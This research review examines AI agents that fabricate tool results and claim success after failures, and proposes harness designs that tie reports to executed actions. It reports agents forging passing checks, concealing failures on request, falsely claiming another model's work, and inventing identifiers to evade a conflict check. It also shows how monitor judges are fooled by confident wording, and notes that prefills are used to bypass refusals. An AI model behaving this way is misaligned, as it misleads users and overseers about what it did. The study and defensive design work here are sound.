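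In the same harness, GPT-4o invented no results in 50 runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in at least 38.5% of runs and Hermes 3, an open model, in at least 42.5%. So the harness is not the only cause, but it matters a lot. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, and in 93.5% when it could use a dedicated structured format for its calls. The simulated tools probably didn't cause the problem, since in a smaller test with four OpenAI models, invented results were about as common with real tools (11.6%) as with simulated ones (13.8%).

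All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But a newer model could make the same mistake in any harness that lets it keep writing after it makes a tool call.

### Results with nothing usable in them

Waiting for the result doesn't help if the result is empty or unreadable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of an account or the status of a flight. The model had to call a tool, which returned the same unusable reply every time. The main results cover 688 of the questions and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

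Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value without a warning or declined for a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances. Each row below covers 86 questions.

| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A marker saying the value was redacted | OK | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | OK | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
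| A reply without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The model never answered dishonestly in the 172 cases with an explicit error. It did so most often when other text appeared where the value should have been.

The 45.3% figure includes answers that repeat the unusable text, which count as dishonest, so "The current balance is #Zx!!" is in the same category as an invented balance of $4,182.30. A customer would probably notice that the first answer was useless. The lower rate for empty results may matter more in practice, because a model that treats an empty reply as zero gives the customer a believable wrong answer.

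Even an explicit error doesn't always stop an agent from claiming success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. With an ordinary prompt, the models still claimed success in 22.8% of their responses.

Two kinds of request probably produced most of these claims. A fifth of the tasks forced the model to choose between answers, and another fifth pressed it to conceal the failure. Across the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85% on the forced choices, which accounts for 17 percentage points of their overall rate of 28.5%. Requests to conceal the failure must account for most of the rest, because the rate was near zero for neutral requests, urgent requests and requests that mentioned an expected answer.

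This fits Sethi and colleagues' result, since their questions did not put the model under this kind of pressure. If a user insists on a yes or no to "Did the tests pass?", a model that has seen the tests crash must either guess or decline to answer yes or no. A model that conceals a failure because it was asked to may not be mistaken about what happened. However, each kind of request came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

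Newer models had no clear advantage. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false success, at 34.0%, while the much older Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 6.0%.

### When the agent already has the evidence

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading coding agents on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as setting up a chain of dominoes or folding a T-shirt. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Each time an agent moved a robot arm, it received new pictures from all the cameras. The agent decided when to stop, either by declaring the task done or by giving up. A separate program checked the outcome, but the agent never saw the result.

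Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. The published percentages imply that both agents also claimed completion in nearly all the episodes where they succeeded. A claim was therefore weak evidence of success. It raised the probability of success from about 70% to 74% for Claude Code and from about 72% to 78% for Codex.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed to tell whether they had completed the task. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the task instructions and the last pictures the agent received before declaring the task done. This judge rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it accepted more than 95% of each agent's true ones. The figures cover 23 of the tasks, leaving out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final picture, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent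 completed.

In one episode, Codex reported that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain and that one had fallen during handling, but still declared the task done. The judge looked at the same pictures and pointed out that the fallen domino left no continuous chain.

For Codex, the agent and the judge were the same model, so the difference must come from the rest of the context and the task. The agent had a long history of its own plans and actions and was choosing its next step, while the judge only had to say whether the task had succeeded. As with the woman who recognised her paralysis on video, it is unclear whether something outweighed the evidence or the agent never made the comparison. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without making another observation before finishing, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims this way.

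Telling an agent that a particular grasp or placement had failed helped little. The share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16), with only 60 episodes in each condition. When the robot also retried automatically, the share was 75.0% (15 of 20), but the number of false claims was higher because more episodes failed. Checking each movement may also miss some failures, because a robot can grasp and release every piece successfully and still leave one in the wrong place.

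An agent can also make fewer false claims of success overall while claiming success in a larger share of its failures. When Claude Code wrote short programs instead of giving one command at a time, the share of failures it claimed as successes rose from 71.1% to 86.4%. But it failed less often, so its false claims fell from 27 to 19 per 90 episodes.

### Why the rates differ between robot benchmarks

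*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates on 25 simulated robot tasks, which each agent attempted three times. The three agents with the most successes ended their failed attempts as follows.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
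| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |

When an attempt ended without a claim, the agent had run out of tool calls or time, so we can't tell what it would have reported. With those attempts excluded, Claude Opus 5 claimed success in about 48% of its failed attempts in both harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra in about 18%.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex therefore claimed success after most of its failures in RUIBench but after few of them in CodeActionBench. This may be partly because attempts end differently in the two benchmarks. In CodeActionBench, the closing call has a field for whether the task succeeded, which prompts the agent to consider the question. In RUIBench, the agent must either declare the task done or give up, and an agent that has carried out its whole plan may not think of itself as giving up. But the tasks and budgets also differed, so this is only a guess.

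*Done, But Not Sure* suggests that some models may report success as a way to end an episode. Its agents did household tasks using only camera images and had to finish with a report. Across ten models, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. Either the models badly misjudged the scene or they reported success as a default way to finish, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

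The experimenters then told the agents whenever something blocked their path or an object was out of reach. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of both reaching the goal and reporting it correctly rose by 13.0 points. The share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correctly reported success rose by only 0.9 points. It explored for longer and more often ran out of steps without reporting anything. Better information about individual actions can therefore prevent false reports without leading the agent to report correctly.

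Agents that work only with text can also miss evidence that a different call ran from the one they wrote. In another experiment, Gurram intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one detail before the harness ran it, for example replacing London with Manchester. The agent had written the right call, so the tool's reply was the only clue to the change. The models failed 286 of the 516 tasks that they got right without the change. In 157 of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct detail.

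The agents effectively had an accurate record of their command but did not check the result against it. Some of these errors may be excusable, because a temperature for Manchester can look much like one for London.

### How common false success is

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight model families. A program compared the final state of the system with what the task required and found 1,730 failures. Advani sorted these by the wording of the agent's last message, treating phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" as signs of false success, and "unable" or an offer to transfer the customer as signs of honest failure. This method agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

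| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False success occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations, but in only 15 of the 4,050 telecom conversations.

False success was also much more common in some models than others, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that Qwen's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

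In AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, the share was 75.8%. This figure is not comparable with the others because it covers only failures in which the agent recorded a verdict, and only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. The models were also older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer, as well as the agent, could act and check the result. In the airline and retail conversations, only the agent could change the system. If a telecom agent says that a phone is working again and the customer can see that it isn't, the conversation will probably continue.

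But telecom is the only domain of this kind in the study, and its tasks also differ from the others, since fixing a phone is unlike changing a booking. Advani's search phrases include a mention of a refund, so they may catch false claims about purchases better than false claims about repairs. Missed claims can't explain the whole gap, because telecom's share would reach only 21% even if every unclear case were a false success. A better test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the outcome. Advani also treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

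*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) adds some support. Software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages revealed the mistakes. Agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check. They wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. These comparisons also involve different kinds of task, so they have the same weakness as the telecom result.

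### Why model judges miss false reports

According to Advani, the standard way to monitor agents is to have another language model read what they did and judge whether they succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on a sample of 295 conversations and scored each by the probability that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when Advani gave it the full task specification, which the agents never had.

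Confident wording seems to be part of the reason judges make mistakes. Four of the five judges did better after Advani removed the agent's closing message, although the improvements were small. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in the style of a confident report, which changed the judges' verdict in about 20% to 25% of cases. Because only the wording changed, this test is better evidence of the effect of wording than the observation that judges give high scores to confident agents.

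But wording can't be the whole explanation. In AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, with no closing message, and the best judge scored 0.54. The judges tended to treat a long list of calls as a sign of completion, even when the agent had only looked things up.

A much simpler program did better than the judges. It learned from labelled conversations which words and short phrases tend to accompany false success, and it scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When limited to flagging one conversation in ten for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

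But half of the conversations the detector flagged were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It can detect the style of a conversation that has gone wrong, but it cannot check whether a refund exists. It misclassified the rewritten messages about as often as the judges did.

Gurram's results suggest that people can make the same mistake. Three annotators judged 100 runs by comparing the agent's answer with a description of the task. A program then recalculated what the tools should have returned, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18 runs. In eight of those, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators had accepted it.

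Model judges using the same kind of description also underestimated how much altering the agents' calls increased errors. They estimated an increase of 2.5 percentage points, while the program measured 22.0. Neither the judges nor the annotators knew the correct answer, so their results reflect the method more than their ability.

The judge in RUIBench was much more successful. It saw pictures of the final scene but not the agent's account. It was also a newer model than Advani's judges, so we can't tell which difference mattered. In Advani's study, no judge scored above 0.61 when it saw only the customer's requests and the tool results, without anything the agent had written. Hiding the agent's account may therefore help little unless the judge also has clear evidence of the outcome.

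### Does training reward false reports?

After learning to predict text, most agents are trained further with rewards for good work. If the grader can't always tell whether the work was done, this training may reward false reports. For example, if an agent fails a task and claims success, the grader might accept the claim 20% of the time. If an accepted claim earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the false claim earns 0.2 points on average and an honest admission earns nothing. The admission would need to earn more than 0.2 points to be the better choice. A perfect grader would remove the false claim's advantage, but the agent would still have no reason to admit failure if admissions still earned nothing.

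Advani's results show how a grader could create this incentive. When judges compared a false success with an honest failure, they rated the honest failure as less complete in 70% to 82% of pairs. This is reasonable in a sense, because an agent's admission that it failed is good evidence that it did. But a developer who trained agents using these scores as rewards would usually reward a false claim more than an honest admission. Advani did not test whether any developer trains agents this way.

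*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents are under pressure to appear finished throughout this later training. It cites OpenAI's report that training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced the model's false claims. This is evidence that rewards can affect how an agent reports, but not that rewards caused the false claims in the first place.

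The problem also seems to have persisted after the remedy. When OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models left a review unfinished, they claimed in 48.4% of those runs that it was complete. This shows that the remedy failed only if GPT-5.6 had the same training as o3.

An agent could also learn from its rewards to ignore feedback without learning to make false claims. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) examines ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks that gives agents a list of the actions available at each step. An agent can choose every action perfectly from this list alone, so one trained there could get a perfect score without reading any description of what its last action did. If it then moved to a setting where the descriptions mattered, it might not have learned to use them.

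A prompt can easily change the behaviour, which is the strongest evidence against a fixed tendency to make false claims. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line marking retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. When they told it to verify the result but gave it no way to declare a failure, the rate was between 4.51% and 6.54%.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they required models to write reports with separate headings for status, evidence, limitations and next action. The rate of false success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% when they only told the models to be transparent.

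So in most of these cases, the model could recognise the failure when asked about it directly. It resembles Logan and Crump's typists, whose fingers slowed after mistakes they didn't report. However, every tool in both benchmarks had failed, so an agent that always reported failure would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how often the same instructions would make an agent report that a successful action had failed.

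Training could still be the cause even though prompts have an effect. It may have taught the models that a user who asks for a value expects to receive one, and the extra line may make a different kind of answer acceptable. Ordinary prompts rarely do this. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts that come with nine widely used agent frameworks, and none included instructions for handling a tool failure.

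False reports also have plausible causes that don't involve reward. In Gurram's harness, a model could produce one by writing too far ahead. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that a model could also learn to make false reports by imitating people who had actually done what they reported.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing three copies of one model. Two would be trained on the same tasks with different rewards. The first would earn points whenever a grader accepted its report, and the second would also earn points for accurately admitting failure. The third would have no reward training. If the third copy made false claims as often as the first, imitation would be a better explanation than reward.

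## Whether language models can tell their own output from inserted text

A language model gets its earlier words back as text, which the harness labels as the model's own. But whoever runs the harness can put other text, called a prefill, under the same label. A model that relied on the label alone would count words it never wrote as its own, so it needs other evidence of what it meant to say.

### A word the model did not choose

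In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such evidence by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text it reads. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations at some other point, which researchers call injecting it, makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

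The experiment then went as follows:

1. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind.
2. The experimenter filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually called it an accident.
4. The experimenter repeated the conversation with the same text, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence.
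5. The model now said that it had meant to say "bread", and explained why the word had come to mind.

The model must have invented its explanation in the last step, because the experimenter had chosen the word. It resembled the people who explained why they had picked a photograph they had actually rejected. In the bread example, the explanation was so strained that the model backed away from it. Lindsey still counted this as accepting the word, so the published acceptance rates include some weak acceptances.

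Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the pattern for the inserted word reduced denials more than injecting the pattern for a random other word, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the result. Injecting the pattern after the reply, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether the word was its own partly by what was in its activations before the word appeared.

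The effect was unreliable. It appeared only when Lindsey injected the pattern within a certain range of layers, and it was strongest slightly past the middle of the model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it more strongly than other Claude models. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts per experiment and describes the models' introspective abilities in general as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The success rate of about 20% often quoted for this paper comes from a different experiment, in which the model had to notice and name an injected concept.

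### A comparator with an altered reference

In the comparator model's terms, the feedback y is the word in the reply, and the prediction ŷ is what the language model was inclined to say. The inserted word "bread" normally produces a large error, and the language model disowns it. Lindsey left y unchanged but altered ŷ to match it, and the error shrank. In the opposite fault, the prediction replaces the feedback, but in both cases the comparison itself works correctly and one of its inputs is false.

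Lindsey suggests that attention heads, which look up information from earlier positions in the text, could make this comparison. One of them might match the word in the reply against the earlier inclination. Wu and Xiao's small agents also learned to compare a message with the one they had intended, but their training task rewarded this, whereas nobody trained Claude on injected patterns. Lindsey guesses that the ability helps assistants detect prefills, which people often use to get around a model's refusals.

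It is less clear that the injected pattern represents an intention to say "bread". The pattern came from when the model was about to discuss bread, so it might represent the plan, the topic or both. The model would give the same answers if it only checked whether it was already representing the topic of bread.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) avoided artificial patterns by swapping activations between two real requests. They asked Llama-3.1-70B either an open question, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", or a specific one about haggis. After answering, the model had to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Models trained as assistants tend to choose a topic before they write their first word, so the activations for the open question should already contain the choice.

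In one test, the model chose its own food, and the researchers then replaced its stored activations for the open question with those for the haggis question. The model then reported a prefill that had not happened. The swap had this effect for all eight topics they tried, though not at every moment they made it. In the opposite test, they prefilled an answer about haggis to the open question, then swapped in the activations for the haggis question. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward it was 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

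These flips are large and go both ways, so they are better evidence of a comparison than the bread experiment's results. But the swap replaced the model's record of the user's question as well as its record of what it had planned. An answer about haggis looks natural if the question seems to have been about haggis, so a model that compared its answer only with the question would give the same verdicts.

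In these models, the activations at each point depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whoever supplies the next word. If an experimenter inserts the word the model would have written, under the same label, the model ends up in exactly the state it would have reached by writing the word itself. The "record of intention" is therefore a record of what the model was likely to say. It can show that a word was unlikely, but a match can't prove that the model wrote it.

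Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five models their own and one another's answers to the same questions, and each model predicted the next word with more certainty when the answer was its own. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest at about 70 billion. The signal behind it tracks how surprising each word is. Transferring only that part of the swapped activations didn't change the models' explicit reports, though the researchers had expected the reports to use the same signal. Similarly, the signal that slowed skilled typists' fingers after a mistake had little influence on what they said about the mistake.

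### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Most of the follow-up work uses Lindsey's other experiment. The researcher tells the model that a "thought" may have been injected, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. This tests whether a model's statements about its internal states depend on those states, but it doesn't test authorship directly.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. When there was an injection, Qwen reported one in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

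If the model could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, such as "boat" for "ocean". "Apple" looks more like Qwen's default guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, which holds that people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the details.

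A good part of the raw detection rate comes from a tendency to agree with strange questions. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often there when asked about an injected thought of its own, so the tendency to agree doesn't explain all of the detection.

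In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, that tendency explained the whole increase in "yes" answers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that injecting patterns into the model made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount whether they asked about the injection or about humans breathing underwater. But when they injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked which, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain that result, so the model did have information about the change, and the yes-or-no question was a bad test of it.

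### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can also answer "no" when its internal activations contain evidence of an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, stopped, and then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they read predictions from the model's later layers, they found a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the last two or three layers.

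They then gave the model a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. This raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. Other results make it doubtful that the model had learned how to find the signal. Its best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question combined with meaningless filler text. A larger Qwen model reached 88.6% with the explanatory document, but in Llama-3.3-70B the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

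Training may be one reason why models deny what they detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma3-27B's detection of injections to two stages. Some internal features respond to the injection, and these switch off others that produce a "no" by default. When the researchers removed the part of the model's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts at all.

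Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division in three smaller models. The models had to say which of ten words had received an injection, or answer "none". A small group of attention heads affected whether a model reported an injection, and one or two other heads affected which word it named. Resetting the first group to its normal state suppressed reports even when the other heads still carried the location.

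The models' answers were also unreliable because they changed with trivial details, such as how the words they could choose from were numbered. When nothing had been injected, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 70% of trials with the words numbered in order, but in only 13% with the same numbers shuffled.

### Recognising inserted turns

These experiments all interfere with a model's activations, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise inserted text without such interference. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions like "tea or coffee?" and, for each model, kept only those it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and asked it whether it had written all of its side of the conversation.

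The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted text the model disowned and the share of its own text it accepted. Guessing scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where in the conversation the text was inserted, and never disowned its own text.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of insertions detected and the share of the model's own text recognized as its own. Opus 4.5 made no false alarms, so the second share is 100%. A balanced accuracy of 68% therefore means that it detected about 35% of the insertions, and 55% means about 9%. If half of all conversations contain an insertion, an answer that the text is not its own is almost certainly right, but an answer that the text is its own lowers the probability of an insertion only from 50% to between 39% and 48%.

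Four of the eight models in this test, all open or older models, hardly ever noticed an insertion. But the researchers asked for an immediate answer with no reasoning, and some models did much better with more help. With the most helpful prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

The Claude models detected inserted text in large part by its style. When a different model had reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 disowned it were nearly five times as high. Rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also had some of the text rewritten in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of these passages, while DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 of the pirate passages it was shown as its own words.

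A model can reject the content of an inserted passage and still treat the passage as its own. In one case, the passage was a claim that waking a niece for school was immoral. When asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 wrote that waking her was fine and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". Typists similarly accepted blame for mistakes that a computer had inserted.

### How the question and the format change the answer

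Wang and colleagues also tested models on longer records, including ordinary chats and attempts to fix real software bugs. Each model saw records of its own work and of other models' work, and had to say which were its own. When testing a Claude model, they left out work by other Claude models. The table gives balanced accuracy for three ways of asking about the coding work and one way of asking about the chats.

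| Model | Coding, standard question | Coding, no mention of insertion | Coding, insertion explained in detail | Chats, standard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 52.7% | 86.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 77.3% | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 55.0% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

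Opus 4.5 recognised its own coding work well but hardly recognised its own chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. The two kinds of record probably contain different clues, such as the format of tool calls, and each model picks up on some of them. A general sense of authorship should have worked for both kinds.

The software that reloaded the records had accidentally left a clue by adding hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 noticed the tags and gave them as a reason for saying that the messages weren't its own. The reasoning was sound and the answer correct, but this has nothing to do with remembering what one wrote. On the chats, its rate of attribution differed by 24 percentage points with and without the tags.

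The third column of the table matters most for everyday use, because users rarely warn a model that it may not have written the words attributed to it. Without that warning, most models fell to about chance level. In a separate test of 14 models, Opus 4.6 was the best at telling original turns from replaced ones when asked. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, nearly all did so without comment.

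### Claiming the work that succeeded

Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models, were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a record in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the tests. When asked whether the work was its own, Gemini said yes and falsely claimed to remember "the whole thinking process."

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) describes the same tendency in writing, where models are generally more likely to claim text they judge to be better. People also use the quality of a result as evidence of who produced it, and this is reasonable for a competent agent. If a model solves 80% of such bugs and the other possible author solves 40%, a success makes the model twice as likely as the other to be the author, all else being equal. But because the inference is based on competence, it leads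 to the same answer for every successful record, whoever wrote it.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and disowned almost every coding record, including most of its own successful ones. This may partly reflect how it understood the question, because the researchers had reloaded all the records from files and so, in a sense, had inserted even its own work into the conversation. When they explained in detail what they meant by insertion, its balanced accuracy rose from 54.3% to 86.3%, which suggests that it could often tell the records apart but had been answering a different question.

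Other models also tend to classify their own writing as someone else's. In *Know Thyself* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written various texts. Always answering no would have scored 90%, but most models scored lower, even though they rarely answered yes. When they had to name which of the ten had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance.

The models' activations may hold more information than these answers suggest. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' activations that could separate a model's own news summaries from human-written ones, even when the summaries were very short. But a classifier could do this by detecting machine-written text in general, so the result doesn't show that the activations distinguish a model's own writing from another model's.

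### What recognising one's own words can establish

If the shop's agent could recognise its own text perfectly, it could look at the call `refund(order="A17", amount=40.00)` in its context and know that it had written that command. This would be useful if somebody might have tampered with the conversation, or if a customer disputed who had ordered the refund.

Even a perfect test of whether an agent wrote a piece of text would not show whether a refund went through, because the agent's tool call is the same whether or not the money moved. The agent also writes the sentence "I've refunded your $40" itself, even if it never made a call, so the test would attribute that sentence to the agent even though the customer could still be without the money.

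Some agents write a tool result themselves and later read it as if the harness had supplied it, as Cavale's model did with its markers. Recognising the "result" as their own writing might help them avoid false reports based on it, because they would know it wasn't feedback. But a model would have to identify the text as its own even though it was labelled as something else, and in *Know Thyself* most models rarely said they had written a text, even when they had. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they didn't test settings in which a model's words alternate with tool outputs and retrieved files, which is where an agent would need this ability.

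The success bias would also do the most damage there. An agent that relies on success to judge what it did would be most likely to claim the refunds that went through and disown the ones that failed or went to the wrong customer, which are the ones where the shop most needs to know who made the call.

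## Designs that tie an agent's report to what was executed

Evidence that a refund has reached the customer has to come from the harness and the payment system, not from what the agent says. One design for supplying this evidence has seven parts. Engineers have tested most of them separately, but not all of them together.

### Seven parts and how each can fail

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
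|---|---|---|---|
| Command record | Every call the harness is about to send | A list of calls that the model can't edit | A call that reaches the tool by another route leaves no entry |
| Result channel | The tool's reply | Text that only the harness can label as a result | The reply is vague or false |
| Pause | A tool call | No more text from the model until a reply or a timeout | A timeout ends the pause without an answer |
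| Prediction | The task and the call | The change that should appear in the ledger | It is so vague that no result could contradict it |
| Read-back | A query to the ledger | The ledger's current entries | The ledger is out of date |
| Comparison | The prediction and the read-back | Match, mismatch or undecided | The check leaves out something important |
| Report | The comparison and the command record | A claim no stronger than the evidence | The model rewords it as a stronger claim |

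The harness should add a call to the command record before sending it. If it waited until afterwards and crashed just after sending a refund, the record would be empty and the agent would deny a refund it had made. If the harness writes the entry first, a crash leaves a call with no known result, which gives the agent a reason to check. The software in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) records each intended action before sending it, and after a failure it queries the target system to find out what happened. Some uncertainty remains in any design because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, there is always an interval between an outside system accepting an operation and the agent's software recording the result.

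A model that could write to the result channel might learn to imitate results, as Cavale's model imitated the markers in its history. The pause prevents the model from writing an answer before the tool has run, a common error in Gurram's harness.

The agent has to state its prediction before acting, because an agent that has already seen the result can adjust what it says it expected. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a robot system in which the model must give, with each movement, an outcome that the cameras should be able to show, and then compare the next observation with it. The system also keeps separate logs of what the model proposed, which commands the software issued and what happened.

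Software can catch some bad calls before they run. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. Across 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Such a check would stop a refund call with a missing order number, but not a correct call that the payment system later loses.

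The comparison needs more than two possible answers. *EchoPath* (2026) describes an agent that operates desktop programs and grades each step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. Its instructions allow "succeeded" only when the expected outcome is visible on the screen or proven by other evidence. A refund that the payment system has accepted but not yet paid would be pending.

### The refund as an algorithm

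The shop's agent has to refund $40 on order A17, once. With all seven parts in place, the procedure is:

1. The harness reads the ledger. If it already shows a refund on A17, the harness stops and tells the agent.
2. The harness gives the task a unique identifier, R-104.
3. The harness stores the prediction, which is that the ledger will show exactly one completed refund of $40 on A17, marked R-104.
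4. The harness adds the call to the command record and sends it with the identifier.
5. The model stays paused until the payment system replies or 30 seconds pass.
6. The harness reads the ledger again, and repeats this at set intervals until it finds a final entry or reaches a deadline.
7. A program compares the entries with the prediction and chooses one of five report states.
8. The harness writes the sentence about the refund from that state and the ledger's figures. The model writes the rest of the message.

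If the agent retries the refund, it must send the same identifier, R-104. A payment system can then make the refund idempotent, so repeating the request has the same effect as making it once. The system stores the result of the first request and returns it whenever that identifier arrives again.

The harness should supply the identifier because models don't use identifiers reliably. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a small open model chose its own identifiers. Three times, the software reported a conflict with an earlier identifier when the model repeated work it had already completed. Each time, the model avoided the conflict by inventing a new identifier, which defeats the purpose of having one.

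### Five report states

The program in step 7 goes through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Report state | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The ledger shows at least one completed refund marked R-104 |
| Not attempted | The command record contains no call for R-104 |
| Attempted | The payment system has definitely refused every call for R-104 |
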